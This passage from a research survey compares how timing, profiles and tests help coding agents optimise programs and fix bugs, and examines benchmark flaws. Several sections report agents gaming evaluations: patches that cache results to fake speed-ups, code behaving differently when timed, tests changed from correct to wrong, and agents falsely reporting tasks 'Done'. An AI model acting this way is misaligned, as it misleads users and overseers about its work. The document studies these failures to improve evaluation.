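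Deng and colleagues follow one GSO task through all five rounds. The task is to speed up `numpy.char.replace`, which replaces a piece of text in every string of an array. In the first profile, most of the time was spent in the function itself and in a general NumPy routine that applies an operation to each string. The agent added a shortcut for simple arguments, which gave a speed-up of 1.40×. In the second round, it avoided converting an array, which raised the speed-up to 2.36×.

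A baseline agent on the same task stopped at the first shortcut it found. In PerfAgent's loop, the new profile showed that a lot of time still went into creating a separate Python object for each string in the array, which no shortcut in the existing routines could avoid. In the third round the agent wrote a dedicated replacement routine in C, which raised the speed-up to 5.56×. The next profile showed that this routine was measuring the length of every string. The agent removed that step and reached 5.87×. Its fifth version reached 5.85×, so the harness kept the fourth, though a difference that small is well within the timing noise.

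The jump from 2.36× to 5.56× is interesting because a timing alone would have shown steady progress at that point but given no reason to examine the objects.

### What each kind of feedback adds

Deng and colleagues ran four versions of the loop to separate the effects of test results and profiles, all with GPT-5.1 and up to five submissions. Depending on the version, the agent got only the timing after each submission, the timing and test results, the timing and a profile, or all three. They compared the four versions with two ordinary agents, OpenHands and Codex.

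The expert-level columns below give the percentage of tasks on which the patch was correct and had a speed-up ratio of at least 0.95, after subtracting patches that a detector flagged for exploiting the benchmark. The other columns give the percentage with a speed-up of at least 1.2× over the original code, including flagged patches.

| Agent and feedback | GSO, expert level | GSO, 1.2× or more | SWE-fficiency-Lite, expert level | SWE-fficiency-Lite, 1.2× or more |
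|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 19.6 | 46.1 | 26 | 47 |
| Codex | 17.7 | 48.0 | 39 | 59 |
| Loop with timing | 29.4 | 67.6 | 46 | 64 |
| Loop with timing and tests | 20.6 | 47.1 | 46 | 64 |
| Loop with timing and profile | 34.4 | 70.6 | 57 | 73 |
| Loop with all three (PerfAgent) | 39.2 | 77.5 | 74 | 83 |

The timing loop does much better than OpenHands on both benchmarks, but the gain isn't due to timing alone. The harness is also different, and the agent has to continue after its first submission. OpenHands could time its edits too, but the timing loop always times them.

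The four versions of the loop give a cleaner comparison because they differ only in feedback. Profiles and tests were each much more useful when the agent also had the other. Adding a profile to the timing loop gained 5 tasks on GSO and 11 on SWE-fficiency-Lite, while adding it to a loop that already had tests gained 19 and 28. Adding tests without a profile lost 9 tasks on GSO and made no difference on SWE-fficiency-Lite, but adding them with a profile gained 5 and 17.

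Deng and colleagues attribute this to the profile leading the agent to ambitious changes and the tests helping it get them right. The SWE-fficiency-Lite results suggest that the tests did more than help correct fast patches that would otherwise have failed. Adding tests to the timing and profile raised the share of correct patches by 7 points, from 83% to 90%, but raised the share at expert level by 17 points. Perhaps an agent that learns of a broken test early can repair a difficult edit and build on it, instead of submitting something safer.

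On GSO, tests on their own raised correctness from 91.2% to 96.1%, or five more correct patches, but 21 fewer patches reached even a 1.2× speed-up. Deng and colleagues report this drop without testing an explanation for it. A plausible one is that the agent became cautious. In PerfAgent's loop, a failed test uses up a submission and returns an error message with no new timing, and the easiest way to avoid failures is to change little. Without a profile, the agent has no evidence that a risky edit is worth trying. Caution would matter more on GSO, where expert patches are long and often involve compiled code, than on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where they are short and mostly in Python. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the share of patches with a 1.2× speed-up stayed at 64%.

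The gain from the profile also varied within GSO and was larger on tasks that involved compiled code. On the 42 tasks where the expert changed only Python, adding the profile to the timing loop raised successes from 19 to 20. On the 60 tasks that also involved compiled code, it raised them from 11 to 15, and adding tests as well raised them to 19. PerfAgent edited compiled code on 48% of GSO tasks, compared with 31% for OpenHands. This fits the idea that a profile helps most where the model cannot find the problem by reading the code.

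Profiles also help with Python code. The profile helped more on SWE-fficiency-Lite, where most tasks need only Python edits, than on GSO. The libraries in these tasks are large, so a slow function is hard to find by reading the code, whatever the language.

### How much about a hundred tasks can show

PerfAgent's overall gain over OpenHands is very unlikely to be due to chance. On GSO, PerfAgent alone reached expert level on 27 tasks, OpenHands alone did on 7, and they tied on the other 68. If the two were equally good, each of the 34 tasks where they differed would be as likely to favor one as the other, and a split at least this uneven, in either direction, would occur less than once in a thousand times. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, the split was 52 to 4.

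The evidence for the smaller differences in the table is weaker. The table gives total successes for these, but not how many tasks were won and lost. Adding tests to timing and profile raised successes on GSO from 35 to 40. At best, the agent won five tasks and lost none, and chance alone would produce a 5–0 split in one direction or the other once in 16 times. The same applies to adding the profile to timing alone, which raised successes on GSO from 30 to 35.

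The drop from 30 successes to 21 when the agent got tests without a profile is also uncertain. If the agent lost 19 tasks and gained 10, a split that uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. The same nine-task drop with fewer gains would be more convincing. There is much stronger evidence that a profile helps when the agent also has tests. Even if the 19-task improvement on GSO came from gaining 29 tasks and losing 10, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about one time in 300, and the improvement on SWE-fficiency-Lite was larger.

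These calculations take each expert target as given, but the targets are somewhat unreliable. Chen and colleagues reran the expert patches three times on each of four types of cloud machine. They checked whether each patch still met the rule that had qualified it for the benchmark, which for GSO is normally a speed-up of at least 1.2× on every selected test. Only 39 of the 102 GSO patches met the rule in every run, and 11 were not reliably faster than the original code or failed to run. For SWE-fficiency, 411 of 498 patches met its rule. *GSO* (2025), which introduced the GSO benchmark, presents comparison with an expert as a way to avoid depending on a particular machine, but the comparison only partly achieves this.

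Deng and colleagues graded all their agents on one type of machine, so unstable targets probably add noise to the comparison without favouring either side. The absolute scores are less reliable, though. For GPT-5.1 in OpenHands they measured an unadjusted Opt@1 of 20.6% on GSO, while Stanford AIMS Lab lists 15.1%. Different machines or missing results could explain this gap, which is as large as some of the steps in the ablation.

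With PerfAgent, GPT-5.1 reached an unadjusted Opt@1 of 44.1% on GSO. Stanford AIMS Lab lists the same figure for Claude Opus 4.7, a much newer model, in the standard set-up. Better feedback seems to have helped GPT-5.1 about as much as switching to the newer model would have, at least on this benchmark.

### Other explanations for the gain

To check whether PerfAgent succeeds only because it gets up to five submissions, Deng and colleagues gave OpenHands five separate attempts at each task and used the benchmark's own grading to pick the best. On GSO, OpenHands reached 26.5% at expert level for $11.01 per task, while PerfAgent reached 39.2% for $2.88.

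On SWE-fficiency-Lite the margin was much smaller. Five attempts and a good selector raised OpenHands from 26% to 68%, against 74% for PerfAgent, which again cost less than half as much. Deng and colleagues call this selector an upper limit because it uses hidden results that no working agent has. That is a fair description for GSO, but on SWE-fficiency-Lite a harness could imitate most of the selection by timing the visible script and running the project's tests. An agent that learns nothing between attempts could therefore get much of the gain on that benchmark, provided the harness uses those timings and tests as an oracle to pick the best finished attempt.

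Shetty and colleagues found in 2025 that eight separate attempts of 50 steps each did better on GSO than one attempt of 400 steps. Their agents were much weaker than PerfAgent's, and the longer attempts added steps but no new kind of information. Each of PerfAgent's later rounds starts with a new profile of the current code, which may be why continuing helped. On GSO, the average speed-up of its submissions rose from 2.5× in the first round to 6.4× in the fifth, while the number of tasks with a failed build or test fell from 53 to 5.

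An agent could also run the profiler itself, which would make the harness unnecessary. Deng and colleagues gave an agent written instructions on how PerfAgent uses the profiler and let it decide when to run it. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, this agent reached expert level on 44% of tasks, well above OpenHands at 26% but far below PerfAgent. On GSO it scored 16.7%, slightly below OpenHands, although it achieved at least a 1.2× speed-up on 67.6% of tasks. The instructions apparently helped it find some improvement but not keep going until it matched the expert. The agent seems to have been free to stop at any time, so the comparison with PerfAgent does not separate the effect of the harness running the profiler from the effect of the harness refusing to let the agent finish.

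How much feedback helps also depends on how well the model can use it. With Kimi-K2, a weaker open model, PerfAgent raised the share of correct patches on GSO from 64.7% to 89.2%, but the expert-level share rose only from 3.9% to 5.9%, a difference of two tasks. On SWE-fficiency-Lite it rose from 22% to 32%. Deng and colleagues found that open models had trouble finding the relevant part of the profile and making the change that followed from it. An error message may be easier to act on, since it often includes the line that failed.

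Many runs on SWE-fficiency-Lite used up their five-dollar budget after one or two submissions, often because the agent spent so much on reading the code. Doubling the budget to ten dollars made little difference, raising the expert-level share from 74% to 77%.

PerfAgent lost seven GSO tasks to OpenHands. On three of them, its patch was fast on the visible script but not on the held-out workloads. The timing feedback was accurate each time but covered only one way of using the function. On the other four tasks, one patch failed the correctness tests, one run used up its budget without submitting anything, and two patches used a less effective method than OpenHands did, though one of these only narrowly missed the 95% threshold.

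### A timing script that rewarded stored results

A flawed timing test can do more harm than one that covers few workloads. SWE-fficiency's scripts run the same workload many times in a row and average the results to reduce noise. A program can therefore compute the answer once, store it and return it on every later run. The average time then drops sharply, but a user who runs the function once on new data gains nothing.

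Deng and colleagues first ran the timing loop on SWE-fficiency-Lite with this average as feedback, and the agent appeared to reach expert level on 62% of tasks. Their detector flagged 18 of the patches for those tasks, most of which stored results between runs, and the adjusted score was 44%. They then repeated the experiment with a timing script that showed the agent only the time of the first run. Flagged patches fell from 18 to 3. The unadjusted score fell to 49%, but the adjusted score rose slightly to 46%.

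So the faulty measurement greatly inflated the reported result and may have slightly reduced real progress. Timing a single run was a better oracle, despite being slightly noisier, because it measured the right thing. Deng and colleagues put the extra variation below 3% on average, which hardly matters when the typical expert patch makes a script more than three times as fast.

Many good optimisations store results for reuse, and whether this is legitimate or an exploit depends on how often real users repeat the same call. GSO's exploit detector uses a language model to compare each patch with the expert's solution and the tests. Shetty and Jain (2025) used it to find that 18% of attempts by recent models on GSO were exploits that passed the correctness tests. Such a detector can miss a subtle exploit or flag a legitimate shortcut, so Deng and colleagues checked every flagged patch by hand.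 They also added a check from SWE-fficiency for programs that behave differently while being timed.

### Slow programs without a slow function to point to

Each task in GSO and SWE-fficiency comes with a script that isolates the slow operation. Chen and colleagues point out that engineers usually start with monitoring data from a large system and have to work out which operation is worth changing.

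*PERFOPT-Bench* (Cui, Ma and colleagues, 2026) leaves more to the agent, which has to decide when to profile and whether a gain is real. Each of the 12 tasks is a correct but deliberately slow program, and the causes range from compiler settings to poor use of memory. Cui and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and harness, and none was the best on more than four tasks. The harness alone seemed to make a large difference. Claude Opus 4.7 made a text processor 23.5 times as fast in OpenCode but only 1.04 times as fast in Claude Code.

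Each of these figures comes from a single run, and results can vary widely between runs. On a task to speed up a data engine, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 reached a 23.2× speedup in the main experiment. In a later pilot with a limited budget, the same agent and model reached 1.65× and 2.39× in two first sessions.

In the pilot, when an agent stopped, it wrote a summary of what it had tried, what it had measured and what it still suspected, and a fresh session continued from the edited code and that summary. All eight second sessions found a further gain, ranging from 2% to 148%. Some of this may just come from the extra working time, but the first sessions had stopped with improvements left to find even though they had an oracle to measure their progress.

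*Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on applications that consist of many separate services. A hotel booking site, for example, might have separate services for searches, prices and reservations that exchange messages over a network. Traffic between services can cause delays that users notice even when each service is fast by itself. Zhang and colleagues created 65 tasks by taking seven open-source applications of this kind and inserting design faults that slowed them down, such as splitting one service into four that have to call each other.

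The score is the percentage of the added delay that the agent removes. If a request takes 10 milliseconds in the original application, 20 after the fault and 14 after the agent's patch, the score is 60. A patch that breaks a functional test or switches off something like security checks scores zero. Agents could run a script that simulates user traffic, but the task description contained no instruction to measure anything.

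Nine combinations of model and harness each attempted every task three times, for 1,755 runs in total. The best combination averaged a score of 42.0. Of the 982 runs that scored zero, nearly half produced working code that broke no rules but didn't make the application faster, because the agents had picked the wrong thing to fix.

One case shows why reading the code was not enough. A film review application had become 141 times slower, mainly because a lock let only one request at a time perform five reads from a cache. The agent looked at this code and dismissed the problem because "the 5 individual gets are cheap", which was true for a single request. With many users at once, every request had to queue for the lock. The agent fixed several smaller faults, but the average request still took almost six seconds.

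Zhang and colleagues then gave Claude Code, running the model Qwen3.7-Max, a tool for running load tests, profiling the services and tracing requests between them. Its average score rose from 39.4 to 47.7, and the share of tasks on which it removed the whole delay rose from 22.6% to 30.8%. On a hotel application, the agent scored 0, 0 and 75.3 in three runs without the tool. In both runs that scored 0, it decided from the code that the services were exchanging too many messages. With the tool, it compared two versions under load, measured response times of 22.2 seconds and 10.8 milliseconds, and traced the difference to a shared database. It fixed both faults and scored 88.8.

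The score of 47.7 with the tool comes from one run. The same combination without it scored 40.1, 40.2 and 37.9, so 47.7 looks like a real improvement, but another combination varied from 34.8 to 46.6 between runs with nothing changed. Scores fell with the tool on Pitstop, a garage management application, and on PetClinic, an application for a veterinary practice. Zhang and colleagues suggest that complicated traces may sometimes overwhelm or mislead the agent, but they did not test this. Since the tool combines load tests, profiles and traces, we can't tell from this experiment which of them the agent needed.

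## Experiments on whether running tests helps agents fix bugs

Better feedback helped agents a lot when they had to speed up a program, but it seems at first to matter much less for fixing bugs. When Lin and colleagues stopped agents from running a project's code, the agents fixed nearly as many bugs as before.

### Banning test runs

The experiment used 200 tasks, the first 100 from SWE-bench Lite and the first 100 from SWE-bench Verified. Three agents tried each task under five conditions, for 3,000 attempts in all. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, and the open-source OpenCode with Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a small open model.

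In the strictest condition, the prompt told the agent not to run tests or project scripts, and the machine lacked the packages the project needs to run. The agent could still read, search and edit the code, and use a bare Python interpreter for small calculations. In the loosest condition, it could run anything as often as it liked. The other three conditions gave it a budget of one test run, a budget of three, or just a reminder that runs have a cost. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent resolved in the strictest and loosest conditions.

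| Agent | Lite, ban | Lite, free access | Verified, ban | Verified, free access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 63 | 64 | 64 | 67 |
| Codex | 74 | 73 | 73 | 75 |
| OpenCode | 7 | 6 | 13 | 14 |

Claude Code and Codex scored an average of 1.25 percentage points lower under the ban, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Claude Code also used 56% to 62% fewer tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) and took about half as long, while Codex saved little.

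Codex hardly ever broke the ban, but Claude Code attempted about 0.8 test runs per task. Roughly half of those attempts gave it a usable pass or fail. With free access, it got about five such results per task. To remove the remaining feedback, Lin and colleagues repeated the Verified tasks with a setting that blocks Claude Code's test commands. It resolved 63%, compared with 67% with free access.

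Two agents fixed between 63% and 74% of the bugs with little or no feedback from running the project's code. For this kind of task, these results refute the strong version of the claim, which is that an agent without a reliable oracle will not, on the whole, improve a program.

The results are less decisive about the weak version. In 363 of the 400 pairs of attempts by Claude Code and Codex, the outcome was the same with and without the ban. The agent succeeded only with free access in 21 pairs and only under the ban in 16. If the pairs are treated as independent, the ban's true effect could plausibly be anywhere from raising the success rate by about two points to lowering it by about four. Lin and colleagues' statistical test could confirm that the gap was less than five points in only one of the six comparisons, Codex on Verified. If outcomes flipped as often as they did in this study,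 a new study would need roughly 500 tasks per agent to have a good chance of detecting a real gap of four points, the size that the enforced ban suggested.

Only Codex kept roughly to its test-run budgets, so only its results show the effect of limited feedback. With a budget of one test run, it attempted about 1.2 per task and resolved 68% of the Lite tasks and 72% of the Verified tasks, no better than when running tests was banned. With the same budget, Claude Code attempted about six runs per task and OpenCode about twelve. OpenCode still resolved more tasks with this budget than in its other conditions, 14% of Lite and 17% of Verified. With free access, it submitted no patch on nearly half the tasks. Lin and colleagues attribute the missing patches to test output filling the model's context window. That can't be the whole explanation, since OpenCode ran about as many tests with the budget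 as without it.

### What the test runs told the agents

Agents normally run tests often. Lin and colleagues counted an average of 8.8 test runs per task in 7,745 published records of SWE-bench attempts. But many of the test runs in their own experiment provided little information.

Before editing anything, an agent can run code to reproduce the bug and find its source. On the tasks that Claude Code solved both with and without the ban, it made 164 such runs when it had free access, and fewer than half gave any clue to where the fault was. The others hit missing packages, for example, or reported only that all tests had passed. Claude Code hardly needed these runs to find the fault, because on those tasks it edited a correct file 97% of the time with free access and 98% under the ban.

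A test run after an edit is supposed to catch mistakes, but it can falsely pass when the edit is wrong. Lin and colleagues looked at the tasks that agents failed under both conditions. At least one test run after the first edit had passed in 81% of Claude Code's failures and in all of Codex's. This measure can overcount false passes, since it includes an early pass even if a later run failed. Still, the figures are what one would expect if agents mostly run tests that already passed with the bug in place.

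Test feedback often led to no change in the code. Between 54% and 66% of attempts by Claude Code and Codex consisted of a single edit, depending on the agent and condition. Codex changed its code after a test run on only 31% of tasks, even when it could run tests without restriction.

Lin and colleagues found no sign that running tests mattered more for complicated fixes, although these are harder to get right by reading alone. On the 13 Verified tasks where the developers' fix changed at least four separate places in the code, Claude Code resolved six under the ban and three with free access. Thirteen tasks are far too few to conclude that running tests did harm, but the results don't suggest that it helped.

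### Asking for more tests, or fewer

If the existing tests don't cover the bug, the agent has to write one that does. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) studies how much this helps on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. It uses Mini-SWE-Agent, whose only tool is a command line. The agent's standard prompt recommends testing edge cases and leaves other testing decisions to the model.

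Models differ widely in how often they write test files, and the ones that write them most often are not the ones that resolve the most tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file on 84% of tasks and resolved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote one on only 2.4% of tasks and resolved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote one on 98% and resolved 63.4%. This comparison can't show how much the test files helped, because stronger models may need them less.

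Chen and colleagues therefore kept each model and changed the prompt. They asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro to write at least one new test file, and asked Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner to write none. GPT-5.2 complied on nearly every task and resolved 359 tasks, the same number as before, with 27 newly solved tasks offsetting 27 new failures. Gemini 3 Pro resolved 5 fewer tasks when asked to write tests. Without new test files, Kimi resolved 13 fewer tasks but used 49% fewer input tokens, and DeepSeek resolved 9 fewer but used 33% fewer input tokens.

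None of these differences is statistically significant, but Chen and colleagues warn that this does not show the two ways of working are equally good. For Kimi, the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 percentage points. Both models that had to stop writing test files did slightly worse, losing 113 tasks and gaining 91 between them. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in seven. GPT-5.2's 27 gains and 27 losses do not show that tests help on some tasks and hurt on others, because each prompt ran only once per task and a model's results can vary that much between identical runs. The change was also milder than Lin and colleagues' ban, because an agent that writes no test file can still run the project's tests or a short script.

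The test files may have made so little difference because they printed values more often than they checked them. A check such as `assert result == expected` fails if the value is wrong, while `print(result)` only displays it. On the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 solved, its test files had an average of 20 lines that printed a value and 5 that checked one. Prints outnumbered checks for all five models that wrote enough test files to analyse.

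A printed value can help with diagnosis, but the model that wrote the patch still has to decide whether the value is right. If it misread the issue, it will probably accept a wrong value, for the same reason that a patch and a test by one author can share a mistake.

### Changing the quality of the test

The ban and the prompts changed how much the agents tested. A more direct way to check the weak version of the claim is to keep the repair agent fixed and vary the quality of its tests. Tao and colleagues did this on SWE-bench Verified with ExecCritic, their system in which one agent writes a test and another repairs the code.

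The test agent reads the issue and the unrepaired code, then writes a test and the command that runs it. The harness runs the test on that code. If the test passes, it cannot detect the bug, so the harness rejects it and the test agent tries again, up to five times. The harness keeps the first test that fails because the program's behavior differs from the expected behavior, not because a package is missing.

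From then on, the test does not change. The harness runs it on the repair agent's first patch and returns the output if the patch fails. The repair agent can then revise the patch up to five times, and the harness submits the first version that passes. If the test agent never produces a test that fails on the old code, the harness submits the first patch.

This rule removes tests that would pass whatever the repair agent did, but it keeps tests with a wrong expectation. Suppose the issue is that a shop program accepts negative prices, and the test requires a type of error that the project doesn't use. The test fails on the old code, but it also fails on every correct fix. To find out how often this happens, Tao and colleagues also ran the tests on the developers' own fix, without showing the agents the result. In the table, a test is valid if it fails on the old code and passes on the developers'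 fix. Both agents use Qwen-3.5-35B, except where the tests come from elsewhere.

| Source of the test | Tasks with a valid test (%) | Resolve rate, untrained repair agent (%) | Resolve rate, trained repair agent (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No test | – | 61.2 | 68.3 |
| Untrained Qwen | 22.2 | 57.3 | 64.6 |
| Trained Qwen | 62.2 | 64.1 | 72.6 |
| GPT-5.6 | 87.8 | 65.3 | 73.5 |
| The benchmark's held-out tests | – | 69.4 | 77.6 |

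Among the generated tests, the resolve rate for both repair agents rises with the share of valid tests. This is good evidence for the weak version, since only the test changes within each column.

The repair agent scored lower with the weak tests than with no test. The no-test score is based on the agent's first patches, so a lower score means the agent replaced correct patches with wrong ones more often than the reverse. False fails do more harm here than in a loop that starts from scratch each time, because the agent goes on editing code that was already right. The agent may submit a patch that fails the test, but it evidently didn't do so often enough to prevent the drop in score.

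The last row shows the effect of nearly ideal feedback, which came from the held-out tests that check whether the bug is gone. This feedback raised the untrained agent's score by 8.2 points, a net gain equal to about one in five of the tasks that its first patch had failed. On most of the other failed tasks, the model did not find the right fix even with a failing test from the benchmark itself.

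Together, the two trained agents reached 72.6%, which is 11.4 points above the untrained repair agent without tests. Training improved the repair agent's first patches by 7.1 points, and feedback from the test agent added the other 4.3. The test agent learned first from 5,000 examples generated by another model, then from rewards for tests that accepted correct patches and rejected wrong ones. Tao and colleagues point out that the full system uses more compute than the baseline, so some of the gain may come from the extra compute.

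*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) also requires a test to fail on the unrepaired code. Out of 52 tasks, a set of mechanisms that includes this rule raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. These results come from single runs and don't separate the rule's effect from that of the other mechanisms.

### Asking for a better testing technique

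Most users won't train a test agent, but they can ask an agent to use a particular testing method. In September 2026, Dan Luu, a former verification engineer, compared such requests in *How well do agents use test/verification techniques?* The agents had to implement Zstd, a data compression format, in Rust. They had the published specification but no internet access, and hidden tests graded the result.

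The 26 prompts differed only in an added instruction, such as "use test-driven development", "make no mistakes", or the name of a testing or proof tool. One prompt had no added instruction. Four more conditions gave the agent a "skill", a file of written advice about testing. Codex with GPT-5.6 ran 80 times per condition at each of two effort levels, and Luu measured how often the finished program passed every hidden test.

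No technique stood out. The prompt with no added instruction scored well above average, and "make no mistakes" scored slightly higher, which Luu attributes to luck. Test-driven development (writing a failing test before the code) scored below average, even though agents wrote twice as many tests. A short skill that Luu wrote in about two minutes scored highest. It told agents to think of likely mistakes and choose inputs for which a correct and an incorrect program would give different results, but the agents followed only part of it.

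Luu warns against trusting the ranking because the results are so noisy. One popular skill scored almost as well as the plain prompt, partly because seven agents never opened it and all seven wrote fully correct programs.

The records of the agents' work are more informative than the scores. Agents mostly wrote the same tests as usual and applied the requested technique superficially. Of the 160 agents that Luu asked for differential testing, none wrote two full implementations to compare. When agents worked something out twice, they tended to make the same mistake both times.

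When asked to fuzz a program (test it with random inputs), agents mostly fed it random bytes, which it rejected as invalid. Only 10 of 160 generated random data with the right structure, and half of those found real bugs. Agents that used Verus, a tool that can prove that code meets its specification, instead proved unimportant facts about arithmetic. One proof's conclusion only restated its assumptions.

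Many false passes came from poorly chosen inputs. Zstd requires a program to read some data in the reverse of the order it was written, and agents often got this wrong. Their tests missed the bug because they used palindromes, which are the same in both directions. Another feature splits data into four streams. Some agents tested it with four identical streams, so a program that mixed them up would still pass.

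Luu got similar results from 40 runs per condition on IMAP, a protocol for reading email. The agents were writing programs from a specification rather than fixing bugs, and all of them could run their code, so the comparison doesn't measure how much running code helps agents fix bugs. It does show that an agent with a full set of testing tools may still build itself a weak oracle.

In an earlier project, Luu had an agent implement a board game with ambiguous and sometimes contradictory rules. The agent sometimes changed a correct test into a wrong one, and after a while it was only replacing old errors with new ones, which shows why freezing tests can help. A friend had implemented the same game by a different approach, so the two programs could be used for real differential testing. Comparing them exposed about ten bugs in each.

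### Bug reports that contain the answer

Even a good test adds little if the issue text already contains the same information. One SWE-bench Verified task concerns `nthroot_mod`, a Sympy function that finds whole numbers whose *n*-th power leaves a given remainder *a* when divided by *p*. The person who reported the bug explained that zero is a solution whenever *a* is a multiple of *p*, that the function does not check for this case, and that the result of `nthroot_mod(17*17, 5, 17)` should include zero. An agent that reads this has a diagnosis, a test input and the expected output, so it only has to find the function and add the missing case.

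Another issue, from Django, is a request to stop the login code from querying the database when the username is missing. The developers' fix was two lines long, and the issue text describes it almost exactly.

Not every report is this helpful, but the screening for SWE-bench Verified favoured reports like these. Rombaut lists overly detailed issue descriptions among the benchmark's known problems because they inflate resolve rates. They would also shrink the measured benefit of running tests, because they make *p* in the earlier formula, the chance that an attempt is right, high before the agent has run anything.

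A slow program rarely comes with a report of this kind. Its user knows that it is slow but not which function takes most of the time, which a profile can show. This difference probably explains much of the contrast between fixing bugs and making code faster.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

The description of the `nthroot_mod` task covers only one of the three issues that the developers fixed at once, but the held-out tests check all three. As a result, models often fix the described bug correctly and still fail. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) uses this task to illustrate one of the company's reasons for no longer reporting scores on the benchmark, which it had helped to create.

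OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 tasks, choosing ones that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insist on details of one particular solution. A task from the project Pylint, for instance, has tests that import a function named `get_annotation`. The issue text never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails.
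- In 18.8%, the tests check for behaviour that the description does not ask for, as with `nthroot_mod`.
- The remaining 5.1% have other faults.

That makes about 82 faulty tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark, even if every task outside the audit is sound. The *SWE-bench Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that runs the benchmark itself, gives an earlier estimate of 5% to 10% and now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

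An agent can't discover the name `get_annotation` by running the old code, so faulty tasks tend to count as failures with or without test runs. This shrinks the measured gap only slightly. If a sixth of the tasks fail either way, a true gap of 1.5 points on the others is measured as 1.25. The faults have a larger effect on how much an agent could gain. If an agent resolves 64% of tasks without running anything, perhaps only 20 of the remaining 36 points are on sound tasks.

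Faulty tasks also make ExecCritic's results with the held-out tests harder to interpret. When the Pylint test fails, its error message includes the missing name, so the agent can add a function with that name. Part of the 8.2-point gain may therefore come from revealing hidden requirements rather than from helping the agent find the bug.

### Fixes that models remember

OpenAI's other reason was that models had seen the answers. The tasks come from public projects, which many companies use as training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks, and each could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks.

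GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a new parameter called `edit_only`, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. The model recalled in its reasoning that Django had added such a parameter around version 4.1.

An agent that remembers a bug's fix gains little from running tests, so memory could hide much of the benefit of running them. This is a concern for the studies above because the ban experiment ran Codex with GPT-5.2, and Chen and colleagues included the same model among those they tested.

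Lin and colleagues checked for memorisation by comparing an agent's patches with and without the ban. If the agent were reproducing a memorised fix, the two patches should usually be the same. They were identical in 24% of cases for Claude Code, 14% for OpenCode and 1% for Codex, so word-for-word reproduction is an unlikely explanation for most of the results. But a model can use a memorised idea for a fix, or a memorised detail such as `edit_only`, and still write different code each time.

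They also point to OpenCode, whose Qwen model finished training before the release of SWE-bench Verified. OpenCode resolved 10% of tasks on average with or without the ban. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the model could still have seen the fixes. The Verified tasks come from the original SWE-bench of 2023, and their fixes were public before that. A difference would also be hard to detect in an agent that resolves only one task in ten.

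### Newer models and a harder benchmark

The models in the ban experiment are well behind the best ones at the end of 2026. A stronger model might need tests less, because more of its first patches are right, or it might use them better. Tao and colleagues provide some evidence on this, because they also ran their system with GPT-5.6 in both roles. On SWE-bench Verified, it resolved 81.5% of issues with no test, 85.7% with its own frozen tests and 89.7% with the held-out tests.

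GPT-5.6 started 20 points above Qwen and still gained as much from good tests. With the held-out tests, it solved about 44% of the tasks that its first patch had failed, compared with 21% for Qwen, so the stronger model was better at turning a failure message into a fix. But with its own tests, GPT-5.6 resolved slightly more than 84% of the tasks, and according to OpenAI's audit, at most 84% are sound. Some of its successes must therefore be on faulty tasks, where a model has to guess or remember the hidden requirement.

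OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, which has larger tasks, and found much less memorisation on it. On Pro, GPT-5.6 resolved 61.6% of tasks with no test, 62.3% with its own tests and 73.4% with the held-out tests. The held-out tests helped more than on Verified, adding 11.8 points instead of 8.2, but the model could not write tests that helped nearly as much. Tao and colleagues suggest that one generated test covers too little of what these tasks require. The median Pro task has three held-out tests for the new behaviour, compared with one on Verified.

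Thinking more carefully before writing a test may help agents fix bugs. *Enforcing Code Reasoning in Agentic Scaffold for More Effective Issue Resolution* (2026) presents a system called DeskCheck and tests it on a subset of SWE-bench Pro. In one comparison, two versions both wrote and ran tests. The version that first had to reason explicitly about the inputs and their expected outputs resolved 68% of the tasks, compared with 61% for the version that didn't have to.

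## How agents decide that they are finished: evidence from their work records

The bug-fixing experiments varied which checks an agent could run. In everyday use, the agent also chooses which of them to run, interprets the results and decides when to stop. Premature completion means stopping while some requirements are unmet, usually with a report of success. Agents' work records show how often this happens and, less clearly, why.

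### From a passed check to a finished task

The model normally decides when to end the loop. It usually relies on checks that it chose or wrote itself, and when they pass, it treats the whole task as finished.

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user wanted an agent to update a pull request (a proposed change to a shared project). The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done". But it had uploaded the result to the wrong repository, so the pull request still showed conflicts. The tests didn't detect this because they covered only the merged code.

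Even an official test can mislead an agent in this way. *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) describes a Django issue in which calling `flush()` on one of Django's output objects, which should send any stored text to its destination at once, had no effect. A small Qwen model left that fault in place and instead made every write flush automatically. The official test writes text, calls `flush()`, writes more text and then checks whether a flush happened at any point. The automatic flushes passed this check, and the model reported the bug fixed. When Gao cleared the record of earlier flushes and then called `flush()`, nothing happened. The patch also crashed on outputs without a flush operation, which had worked before.

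The tests that agents write for themselves can be weaker still. *All Smoke, No Alarm* (Banik, Chowdhury and Shamim, 2026) analysed 86,156 changes to test files in pull requests by five agents, using data from December 2024 to July 2025. A program searched the added lines for assertions and counted an oracle as strong if the test compared a value with an expected one, or looked for a particular error, type or item. Among newly created test files, the share with a strong oracle ranged from 18% for Codex to 67% for Claude Code. A test with no assertion passes whenever the code runs without crashing, so passing every test can be very weak evidence that the code is correct.

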